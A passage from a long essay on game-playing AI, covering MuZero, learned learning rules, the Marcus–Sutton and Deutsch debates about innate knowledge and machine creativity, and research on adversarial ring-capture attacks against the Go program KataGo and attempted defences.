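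- The first part converts the board, or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into an array of numbers called the hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored.
- The third takes a hidden state and predicts move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

The search starts from the hidden state for the current position and looks ahead by applying the second and third parts repeatedly.

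Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all three parts together. They took a position from an earlier game, ran the model through the five actions that had followed it, and compared its predictions at each step with the search results, the outcomes and the points scored. The hidden state only had to contain what the model needed for these predictions, so it did not have to resemble a board.

MuZero removed the rules from three places in the search. A learned model, rather than the rules, now predicts what a move leads to. Beyond the current position, the search can consider illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to avoid them because they never occur in the training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same value.

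MuZero matched AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model was accurate enough for it to play as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules, even when searches lasted ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as those in training. In Atari, it outscored the human testers in 51 of 57 games, and R2D2, the strongest earlier method, in 42.

MuZero still relied on the real rules in some ways, so the claim that it did not know them needs some qualification. It played every training game under those rules, which determined the winner, and it received a list of legal moves at the start of each search. The programmers also designed a separate way to encode actions for each game. For chess, the encoding specifies where a piece starts, where it lands and what a pawn becomes when it reaches the last rank. MuZero also kept tree search, convolution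 and the numerical reward.

DeepMind also used different settings for the two kinds of game. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Board games gave a reward only at the end, while Atari games gave points along the way, with later points counting slightly less. In chess, the input included the last 100 positions so that the network could predict draws correctly. MuZero learned each game separately, so no single trained network played both Go and Atari.

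With MuZero, DeepMind took out more human knowledge, in this case the full rules, and still achieved the same success, which Marcus had thought unlikely. In terms of his formula, k (built-in knowledge) went down, because the search no longer had the full rules, but a (algorithms) went up. AlphaZero had no algorithm for learning a model of its environment, and the Atari program had no tree search. MuZero has both, so in this sense it did need more machinery than either. Marcus seems not to have expected that the additional machinery would be for learning, and would reduce the knowledge that programmers had to supply.

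He also underestimated search in video games, where he thought it had little value. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with R2D2's, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. But giving the fully trained MuZero more time to search helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because its model of the Atari games was less accurate.

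The six games in which MuZero did worse than people are better evidence for Marcus. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, while the human testers averaged 4,753. The player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring at all, and people already have some idea what keys and ladders are for. That knowledge can't fully explain the gap, since R2D2 lacked it too and scored 2,061. But with so little built in, MuZero also needed 20 billion frames of each game, which is more than ten years of continuous play.

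### Learning the learning rule

People wrote the learning rules for all four programs, including the formula for how a game's result changes the network. DeepMind has since had some success in automating the design of such rules too.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used toy environments to discover a learning rule that also worked to some extent on Atari games. In 2025, *Nature* published a much stronger rule, DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues.

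An ordinary learning rule specifies what a program should predict, such as the final result, and how to correct the predictions. In DiscoRL, the learning program (the agent) also makes predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. A second network, the meta-network, determines how these predictions and the agent's choice of actions should change. The meta-network starts with random settings, so its rule is useless at first. Many agents then use it to learn different games. The system uses their performance to calculate how to adjust the meta-network so that agents would learn better, and repeats the process. Finally, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

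A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in two other collections of games that had not been used to discover it. Oh and colleagues then added those collections and discovered a second rule from 103 games. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that it improved as they used more games, and a wider variety of them, to discover it.

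A lot of human design remains. People made the 103 games, chose the score as the goal, and decided how to build and train the meta-network. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the several ways to learn such a rule. The successes are also for single agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) explains that settings with several learners are harder because whenever one agent changes, the others face a different problem. The problem also changes in this way during self-play in Go, and DiscoRL's benchmarks did not include a two-player board game.

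Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to remove the human-made games too. He replaced them with 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than those trained with the random starting rule on all 26 test games, including six made by people. But DQN, the human-designed method behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, did better than the resulting rule on 25 of the 26.

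This is a weak test of what the idea could achieve, because Gaspard used about 616 GPU-hours, whereas DeepMind had used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. It also involved human design, since Gaspard chose the general form of the games and kept only those in which a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple strategies.

DiscoRL complicates Marcus's formula. The discovered rule is innate to a new agent, since it is there before the agent has any experience, but no person wrote it. Marcus discusses a similar case, evolution, which he regards as a way of producing built-in knowledge and not as an alternative to it. That seems right, but it means that knowledge can be innate without being supplied by the programmers. Whether a program runs on its programmers' knowledge depends only on what they supplied.

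### Should programmers build in more?

Marcus thinks AI researchers should build more into their systems. In an October 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, he presented a provisional list of ten candidates, including representations of objects, causality, places and paths, cost-benefit analysis, and translational invariance (the ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears). LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus found this odd because LeCun is best known for his work on convolution, which builds in translational invariance.

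In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually assume their computing power is fixed, so they add human knowledge to get better results. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period somewhat longer than a typical project, general methods get better results. One of his examples is the chess program Deep Blue, whose success through massive search dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

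Sutton's advice conflicts directly with Marcus's list. Sutton says programmers should not build in simple ideas about things such as space, objects and symmetries, because the world is too complex for them. He thinks programmers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover this complexity.

Marcus and Sutton can both claim AlphaGo's tree search as support, since Marcus considers it innate structure and Sutton considers search a general method that makes use of computation. The other components are more useful for choosing between their views. DeepMind removed the human games, the ladder features, the playout patterns, the use of rotations and reflections, and finally the rules inside the search, and the program still played as well or better. That fits Sutton's view well. The main exception is convolution, which builds in an assumption about space. DeepMind never removed it, and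 it is on Marcus's list of innate structure.

But removing knowledge increased the amount of training needed. AlphaZero, which did not use symmetry, trained on 21 million games of Go. That was over four times as many as the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which used symmetry to get eight training examples from each position. The programs also differed in other ways, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much symmetry helped. Wu put Go-specific features back into KataGo, which is partly why it needed much less computation.

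Marcus says that the right starting point makes problems learnable given real-world limits on data and computation, while Sutton's claim is about what happens as the limits on computation recede. In Go, these claims can both be true, because a program can play as many games as its owners will pay for, and losing does no harm. Marcus contrasts this with a baby ibex on a cliff, which can't learn to walk by falling many times because a fall could kill it.

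## Who creates the knowledge, the program or its authors?

Marcus and Sutton disagree about what a program should have before it starts to learn, which leaves open who deserves the credit for what it knows afterwards. AlphaZero finished its training with a lot of chess knowledge that nobody had typed in. But one can argue that this knowledge belongs to its programmers because they wrote the procedure that produced it, an argument older than electronic computers.

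### Lovelace, Turing and Samuel

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first asked whether people do any better, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not simply grow out of what their teachers taught them. He then considered a weaker objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who deny this assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Go is a good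 counterexample, because its rules fit on two slides but nobody who learns them sees all their consequences.

Surprise is weak evidence of originality, however, and Turing expected critics to say that the creative act was in the mind of the person surprised. He made a more useful point near the end of his paper, where he proposed building a machine that learns as a child does and noted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Lovelace was describing a machine that carries out steps someone has already worked out. If the teacher doesn't know what the machine has learned, it is hard to argue that the teacher specified it.

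*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by adding up weighted terms, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel supplied a list of 38 terms, and the program worked out which 16 to use and how much weight to give each by playing against itself. He reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

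Samuel did not think this made the machine original. In a 1960 reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring malfunctions. That describes his own program fairly well. He had thought of every term himself, so he could tell from the finished weights what the program had learned. He also wrote that it would be better for the program to generate its own terms, but that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. AlphaGo Zero's network does generate its own, developing ways of describing the board from the positions of the stones, and its programmers cannot simply read them off.

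*Computer Models of Creativity* separates two doubts that people often confuse. Some people doubt that a computer could ever produce work that looks creative. Others say that even if its work matched the best human work, the creativity would be entirely the programmer's. A brilliant move can remove the first doubt but not the second, which depends on a view about how new knowledge arises. David Deutsch has developed such a view in more detail than any other critic of programs like AlphaGo.

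### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, which means guessing at an explanation and then looking for mistakes in it. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that no amount of data can replace the guessing. Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can only fine-tune or choose among hypotheses that somebody already has.

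He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, which is understanding why something is so rather than knowing what to do. Even imitation can require such understanding. Someone who learns to light a fire by watching another person has to guess the purpose of each action, such as cutting a groove in the wood, before they can copy the whole sequence.

Deutsch thinks a chess program does not do this. Every chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and the program's task is to find one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is too big to search completely. Deutsch says that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search further to the branches likely to lead to that goal.

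A general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to, or decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Its goals would be ideas like any others, which it could criticise and replace. A chess program cannot have such thoughts, and Deutsch regards this inability as the means by which it plays chess. He concludes that researchers who want AGI must stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

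This is why Deutsch said, in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), that AI and AGI are "almost the opposite of one another". An AI is meant to do what its makers want, while nobody can specify in advance what an AGI will do. Siskin's summary of one of Deutsch's talks, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, concludes that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

Deutsch raised the question of authorship in the chapter "Artificial Creativity" of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He discussed evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a set of candidate programs and keep the ones that do best. If such an algorithm produces a robot that walks, much of the knowledge of how to walk may have come from the builders, who gave the robot legs, and the programmer, who chose the building blocks that the algorithm could vary. Deutsch suspected that this had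 happened in such experiments. To minimize the programmer's influence, he proposed filling an existing robot's processor with random numbers in place of a program and seeing whether mutation and selection ever got it to walk.

His follower Brett Hall argues in *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It* that evolutionary algorithms do not reproduce natural selection, because they don't create artificial entities that keep evolving towards greater complexity. He takes this as a sign that we do not fully understand evolution, just as we do not understand general intelligence.

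AlphaGo Zero comes fairly close to the experiment that Deutsch asked for, although it is not an evolutionary algorithm. Its network started with random settings, as the processor in Deutsch's robot would. It does not pass the test cleanly, because the programmers also supplied the rules and the search. But it should not fail because people gave it the goal of winning, since they would also have given the robot the goal of walking.

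### Who narrows the search?

AlphaZero's chess results seem to support what Deutsch says about attention. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, so it must have ignored far more of the game tree.

Stockfish's programmers wrote many of the rules that decide which lines it abandons, whereas AlphaZero learned which moves to ignore. Deutsch allows for this, adding in brackets that programmers may make a program confine its own attention. But knowing which moves to ignore is a large part of knowing how to play chess, so if a program can learn this itself, his observation no longer shows that the knowledge came from the programmers. AlphaGo Zero's programmers even widened the range of moves it could consider, by removing the rule against filling in its own eyes.

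People narrow their attention too. Deutsch told TNO that a human player can consider only a few hundred possibilities, while a computer considers billions, and that people work from understanding. So a narrow search cannot distinguish a program from a thinker. His remaining argument is that the program's goal is fixed and that it does not understand what it is doing.

The program may also do some conjecturing of its own. AlphaGo Zero's network proposes moves, and its search tests whether they raise the chance of winning. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery" because they can evaluate what they produce.

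Deutsch could reply that real criticism also applies to the standards by which we judge ideas, and that AlphaGo Zero always judges by wins and losses. Its final standard is indeed fixed, but human Go players have the same one. They argue about and revise intermediate standards, such as how much a strong position in the centre is worth compared with territory in a corner. AlphaGo Zero also revised its judgements of such things throughout its training.

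### "Possible in chess, but not in the economy"

In the *David Deutsch* episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a program trained on financial history could make a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch compared this to inventing the paperclip. He argued that the paperclip makes a fortune because of its inventor's idea, and that a machine that finds complicated trades makes one because of somebody's idea about how to look for them.

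Patel objected that AlphaZero differed from the chess engines of the 1990s because it started as an almost blank network. If such a network learned to trade, he asked, wouldn't it be fair to say that the AI had figured out the trades? Deutsch answered, "I think it's possible in chess, but not in the economy". He said most value in the economy comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that a smartphone would be good to have when most people thought it would not work. He argued that an AGI could have that idea but no AI could.

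He concedes more in this answer than in his essay. If AlphaZero can figure out chess moves, then the program is the source of the knowledge in chess. The comparison with the paperclip also fails in chess. The inventor of a paperclip knows what it does and why it works, whereas DeepMind's engineers knew how to look for good moves but not which moves they would find.

His point about the economy is stronger, but it is about how widely the method applies. Chess has a fixed set of moves and a definite result, so a program can play millions of games and find out which ideas work. A record of past prices contains no result for a product that nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to doubt that AlphaZero's method would have come up with the smartphone, but not to credit AlphaZero's chess to its programmers.

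### Baillie and the designer's meaning

Just after the match in Seoul, the robotics entrepreneur Jean-Christophe Baillie argued in IEEE Spectrum (*Why AlphaGo Is Not AI*) that a general intelligence would have to make sense of the world for itself and develop its own meaning for whatever it encounters. In programs like AlphaGo, he argued, the designer provides all the meaning, and the program does not understand what is going on.

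A symbol inside a computer is only a pattern of numbers, and it has to be connected to something outside the computer before it can be about anything. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Baillie thought a machine would need a body and contact with others to make those connections for itself, so he considered robotics essential to general intelligence.

He is right about AlphaGo's inputs and its goal. A number in one of its input grids stands for a black stone only because a programmer chose that meaning, and the program contains no explanation of why anyone would want to win a game of Go. But his claim that the designer supplies *all* the meaning also covers the processing in between, including how the network groups and compares positions. Researchers can investigate that part by examining what the programs learned.

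### What the programs learned

Over the centuries, Go players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a reasonable result. Silver and colleagues recorded when five common joseki first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, and which corner sequences it played most often at each stage of training.

After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero played most often was a weak one. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a sequence also used by professionals, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent already holds. Later it played a new variation more often, and it eventually favoured several corner sequences that nobody had known.

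Its overall play developed in a similar way. At three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture). By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once.

AlphaGo Zero independently found the familiar sequences, as well as new variations that human players had not found in centuries of playing by the same rules. A sceptic could say that these sequences follow from the rules, which the programmers supplied. But that argument assumes that whoever knows a fact also knows its consequences, which Turing described as a mistake.

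In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the network for many human chess concepts, including material balance, king safety and piece mobility. They took many of the definitions from Stockfish's hand-written scoring. They gave the network positions from human games and recorded the activity in each layer at many points during training. For each concept, they tested whether a linear formula could calculate its value from that activity. If it can, the network must contain the information in an accessible form.

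As training went on, such formulas could recover many of the concepts with good accuracy, though nobody had labelled positions for AlphaZero to show when the king was in danger. This counts against Baillie's claim that the designer supplies all the meaning, at least for meanings that concern only what happens on the board.

The method can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. It can also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so it may make AlphaZero's knowledge look more human than it is. McGrath and colleagues did find one clear difference between AlphaZero and human players, in how their opening moves changed over time. In the earliest recorded human games, players nearly always started by advancing the king's pawn, and they tried more alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero began by trying many first moves and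 narrowed them down.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, looked for concepts that people did not have. The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker ones that it had considered, and looked for patterns of network activity that told them apart. Each pattern was a candidate for a concept. A candidate had to pass two tests:

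- **It had to be teachable.** The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept. They kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
- **It had to be new.** They compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on games between strong human players, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

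Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. Each attempted a set of puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that showed the same concepts, and then attempted a new set of puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second set than in the first, although some improved much more than others.

The study had four players and no control group, so part of the improvement could have come from practice with this style of puzzle. It still suggests that some of the world's best players could learn something from the network. The grandmasters saw moves and continuations but no explanation of the idea behind them. They had to guess the idea, which is how Deutsch says people learn from each other.

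The evidence from Go covers far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim and colleagues, analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen, then compared the two. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns.

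Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after programs became stronger than people. They also played more novel moves, ones not found in the record of earlier games from the same position. These novel moves also improved, so the players were not just experimenting more.

This study uses historical records, and other things changed over the same years, including how professionals train. KataGo also learned by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, so its estimates could favour people who imitate such programs. This is a smaller problem than it seems because KataGo plays much better than any professional, so its estimates are still useful. Even players who only memorised the programs' moves would have learned something about Go that neither they nor DeepMind's engineers had known.

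### What this settles

A program's programmers did not supply the knowledge behind a move if they could neither have played it nor explained the reason for it. Both conditions are necessary. Deep Blue's programmers could not have found many of its moves, but they could have explained any of them by saying that the search had reached a position that scored well under rules they had written. Samuel could have said much the same about his checkers program. AlphaZero's programmers can explain how it learned, but to find out why it rates one position above another, they have to study the trained network, as McGrath and colleagues did.

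So AlphaZero's knowledge of how to play well came from its own learning. The 2016 version of AlphaGo got its knowledge partly from its own learning and partly from human games and hand-written features. The programmers deserve credit for the method in both cases, which is probably more useful than any particular move.

Deutsch has resisted this conclusion for AI in general. When TNO's interviewer asked about programs that find regularities in complex data, he said that the knowledge in them "has been programmed beforehand, although perhaps not deliberately", because a programmer can easily give away part of the answer by deciding which data are relevant. His suspicion is reasonable and fits the 2016 program, which had two input planes for ladders, but it does not fit AlphaGo Zero, which received the stones and the recent moves and had to learn what was relevant about them.

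His own view of nature suggests a better way to classify AlphaGo Zero. He told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest can avoid trees in a pattern it has never seen because its genes contain a vast amount of knowledge. He sees no creativity in the wolf. Nobody wrote this knowledge, and the wolf cannot explain it. If knowledge can exist in this form, then AlphaZero's chess can be knowledge without being an explanation or the work of its programmers. It can have arisen without an author and without anyone, including the program, understanding it at the time.

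People disagree about whether this is creative largely because they define the word differently. One of AlphaZero's makers told MIT Technology Review that its insights are creative "because they weren't given to it by humans". Sutton looks for the ability to test ideas, and Deutsch for the ability to explain them and to choose what they are for. AlphaZero meets the first two standards but not Deutsch's.

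None of the studies found explanatory knowledge in the program. Deutsch told TNO that a human champion can write a book about how they won, but a program that beats the champion cannot. Two English chess players, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, wrote the book about AlphaZero, *Game Changer* (2019). Human experts often cannot explain their moves either, and say only that a move felt right, but they can try to explain, and others can then criticise the explanation. AlphaZero produces only moves and numbers, so researchers and grandmasters had to look for the ideas behind them.

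### Does a thinker have to choose its own goals?

The studies also do not show a program choosing its own goals, which Deutsch considers the most important thing missing. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation recorded by Joseph Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker disputed whether this matters. He argued that what a system tries to achieve is separate from how much it knows. People could give a system the problem of finding a new melody or a new cure, and it could be inventive about that problem without having any other goal.

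Deutsch replied that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, nobody working out how to meet the demand for electricity in 2000 would have expected the answer to involve uranium. A machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine should have no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it should have none on its goals. Deutsch said that a creative system needs values to choose between conflicting approaches, such as steam engines and solar energy, and that it must be able to change those values.

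Pinker's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The uranium example shows that restricting a system's ideas in advance is a mistake, but the goal in the example, producing more electricity, stays the same. Choosing between steam and solar power requires judging which is more promising, and a system can revise that judgement while keeping its final goal. AlphaZero does this on a small scale when it learns that giving up a piece can be worthwhile.

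Deutsch's argument works better for problems where the goal is unclear. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast from 2025, he gave the example of a gardener, who has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and works it out while gardening. Many important problems are like this, and self-play doesn't help with them, because there is no result to learn from until somebody decides what counts as a good garden. That would make AlphaZero's method incomplete as a route to general intelligence, but not a step in the opposite direction, since a person who designs gardens also needs to be good at reaching goals once they have chosen them.

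### Goertzel's reply and Deutsch's recent views

Deutsch believes that people can build an AGI, because a universal computer can carry out any computation that a brain can. He thinks they lack a theory. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay in Aeon, he wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and needed a breakthrough in philosophy that would explain how brains create explanations.

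The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, replied the same year in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible and that the specialised programs of the time were not close to it. But he blamed weak hardware, a shortage of funding, and the difficulty of getting many components to work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, rather than the lack of a new philosophy.

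Deutsch and Goertzel both wrote before AlphaGo, so later developments partly test their views. Computers became much more powerful, companies spent far more on AI, and programs came to handle a much wider range of tasks, all without the theory Deutsch was waiting for. This supports Goertzel's views on hardware and funding. AlphaGo also supports his view on integration a little, since its network and its search were each far weaker alone than together. Deutsch could reply that the wider range of tasks is irrelevant, because he does not define general intelligence by the number of tasks a system can do.

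He still holds this position, though he has become an enthusiastic user of language models. He told Sana that they let him write perhaps twice as fast, and that they are going in "a great direction", but one almost opposite to that of AGI. When one of the hosts asked what a sign of AGI would look like, he said it would be a book or a paper explaining what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. Someone could then use that explanation to write a program that has general intelligence.

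Deutsch gave a somewhat different answer to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, a long-standing problem in physics, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He added that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

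The two answers are compatible if we need a theory to build an AGI but not to recognise one. However, a model like GPT-8 would come from the kind of training that Deutsch says researchers will have to abandon. By counting Altman's example as evidence, Deutsch accepts that an observation could prove him wrong, so his position is now easier to test.

Recent results have made the first half of Altman's example less far-fetched. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce within ten days in November 2026, including a candidate framework for quantum gravity and a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The article also reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A candidate framework is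 not a solution, and a system working on a problem that people gave it has not done the second half of what Altman described.

Some people now base their whole case against machine creativity on AI's failure to choose good questions for itself. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts that less than a week after news of the proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI was incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had independently come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That is a fair charge against anyone who used to say that AI could not find important proofs, but less fair to Deutsch, whose 2019 essay already made the choice of goals the dividing line. Still, requiring a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis sets far too high a standard for general intelligence,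 since hardly any mathematician has ever asked one.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the mathematician Braverman (2026) treats choosing the questions as something people should keep doing. He objects that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, and says they should ask what they want to happen. If people keep choosing the questions because they want to, their doing so will be little evidence of whether a machine could.

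## Does the skill hold outside the conditions of training?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, so their knowledge covers the kinds of position those games produced. A person who understands Go can cope with a strange opponent, a smaller board or a question about the position. If a program's skill fails under changes like these, the critics have a stronger case that it learned something narrower than Go. DeepMind never released its programs, so researchers have mostly tested KataGo, Wu's open-source program, which learns by much the same method.

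### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network solely to beat KataGo. They used nearly the same procedure as AlphaZero, but the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. In its search, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would lose almost every game to a strong program, so training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

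The first attacker exploited little more than a loophole. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, when KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. The table gives this attacker's results against unpatched KataGo.

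| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

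The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker loses to human amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent these results, because the Elo scale assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. KataGo's rating is a good guide to its results against ordinary opponents, but not against every opponent.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

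For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before its ring of stones is captured. Yet a ring is captured in the same way as any other group, by running out of liberties.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which also learned by self-play. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. People have since used the ring attack to beat both programs and two others.

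### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker. A KataGo network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without searching, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

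Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was KataGo's own approach, with more ring positions and longer training. Against the May 2024 network, a new attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

In another experiment, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the next attacker won 42% of games against it when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% when KataGo used 512 simulations but 4% when it used 4,096. The defence therefore increased the computing power needed for a successful attack but did not rule attacks out.

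The last defence replaced the convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution, which works on small patches of the board, might lead the network to use a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker. Convolution, the part of the built-in structure that DeepMind never removed, is therefore not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions it would never create.

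KataGo's developer explained this in more detail in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Rings can differ in size, in number of liberties, in the state of the stones inside them, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. The same is true of ordinary fights between groups, but self-play produces many of those and few rings, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings.

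KataGo has since become stronger. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the project has released transformer networks that make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. But Tseng's transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to expect KataGo to withstand them. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. In February 2026, an update to KataGo's published opening analysis for 9×9 boards changed some lines from draws to wins or losses, so the program had been misjudging positions even on a small board.

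### Other board sizes

Marcus raised board size as an objection to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only on 19×19 boards. Wu answered much of this objection by training a single KataGo network on every size from 9×9 to 19×19. Full-board games made up 37.5% of the total at first and half after two days, and among the smaller boards, larger sizes were more common.

Convolution makes this possible, because the same small filters can slide over a board of any size. Combining the whole board into one estimate, such as who is winning, is harder because a larger board gives the network more numbers to combine. KataGo's network summarises each of its internal grids with a fixed number of values, such as the average and the maximum, so the later layers always receive the same amount of input. One of these values is scaled by the board's width, which lets the network adjust its estimates to the board's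 size.

Wu also varied the rules on repeated positions and the points that White gets for moving second, and gave Black extra stones in 5% of the games. One network learned to play under all these conditions, so AlphaGo Zero's designers chose to restrict it to one board size, and the method did not require them to.

But KataGo practised on all eleven sizes, so its success shows that it can learn them together, not that it can transfer its skill to a size it has never seen. Some evidence suggests that even the shared skill is incomplete. KataGo's developers trained a version of the network for several more months on 9×9 games alone, and it became much stronger on that board than the main network. They also offer separate networks for boards larger than 19×19. A strong human player would presumably improve with 9×9 practice too, so this evidence doesn't settle whether people carry their skill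 between board sizes better than KataGo does.

KataGo had more help from its programmers than AlphaGo Zero. Its inputs mark liberties, ladders and territory that is completely safe. During training, its network also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. Wu explains that this helps the program learn where it went wrong. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of each point shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not.

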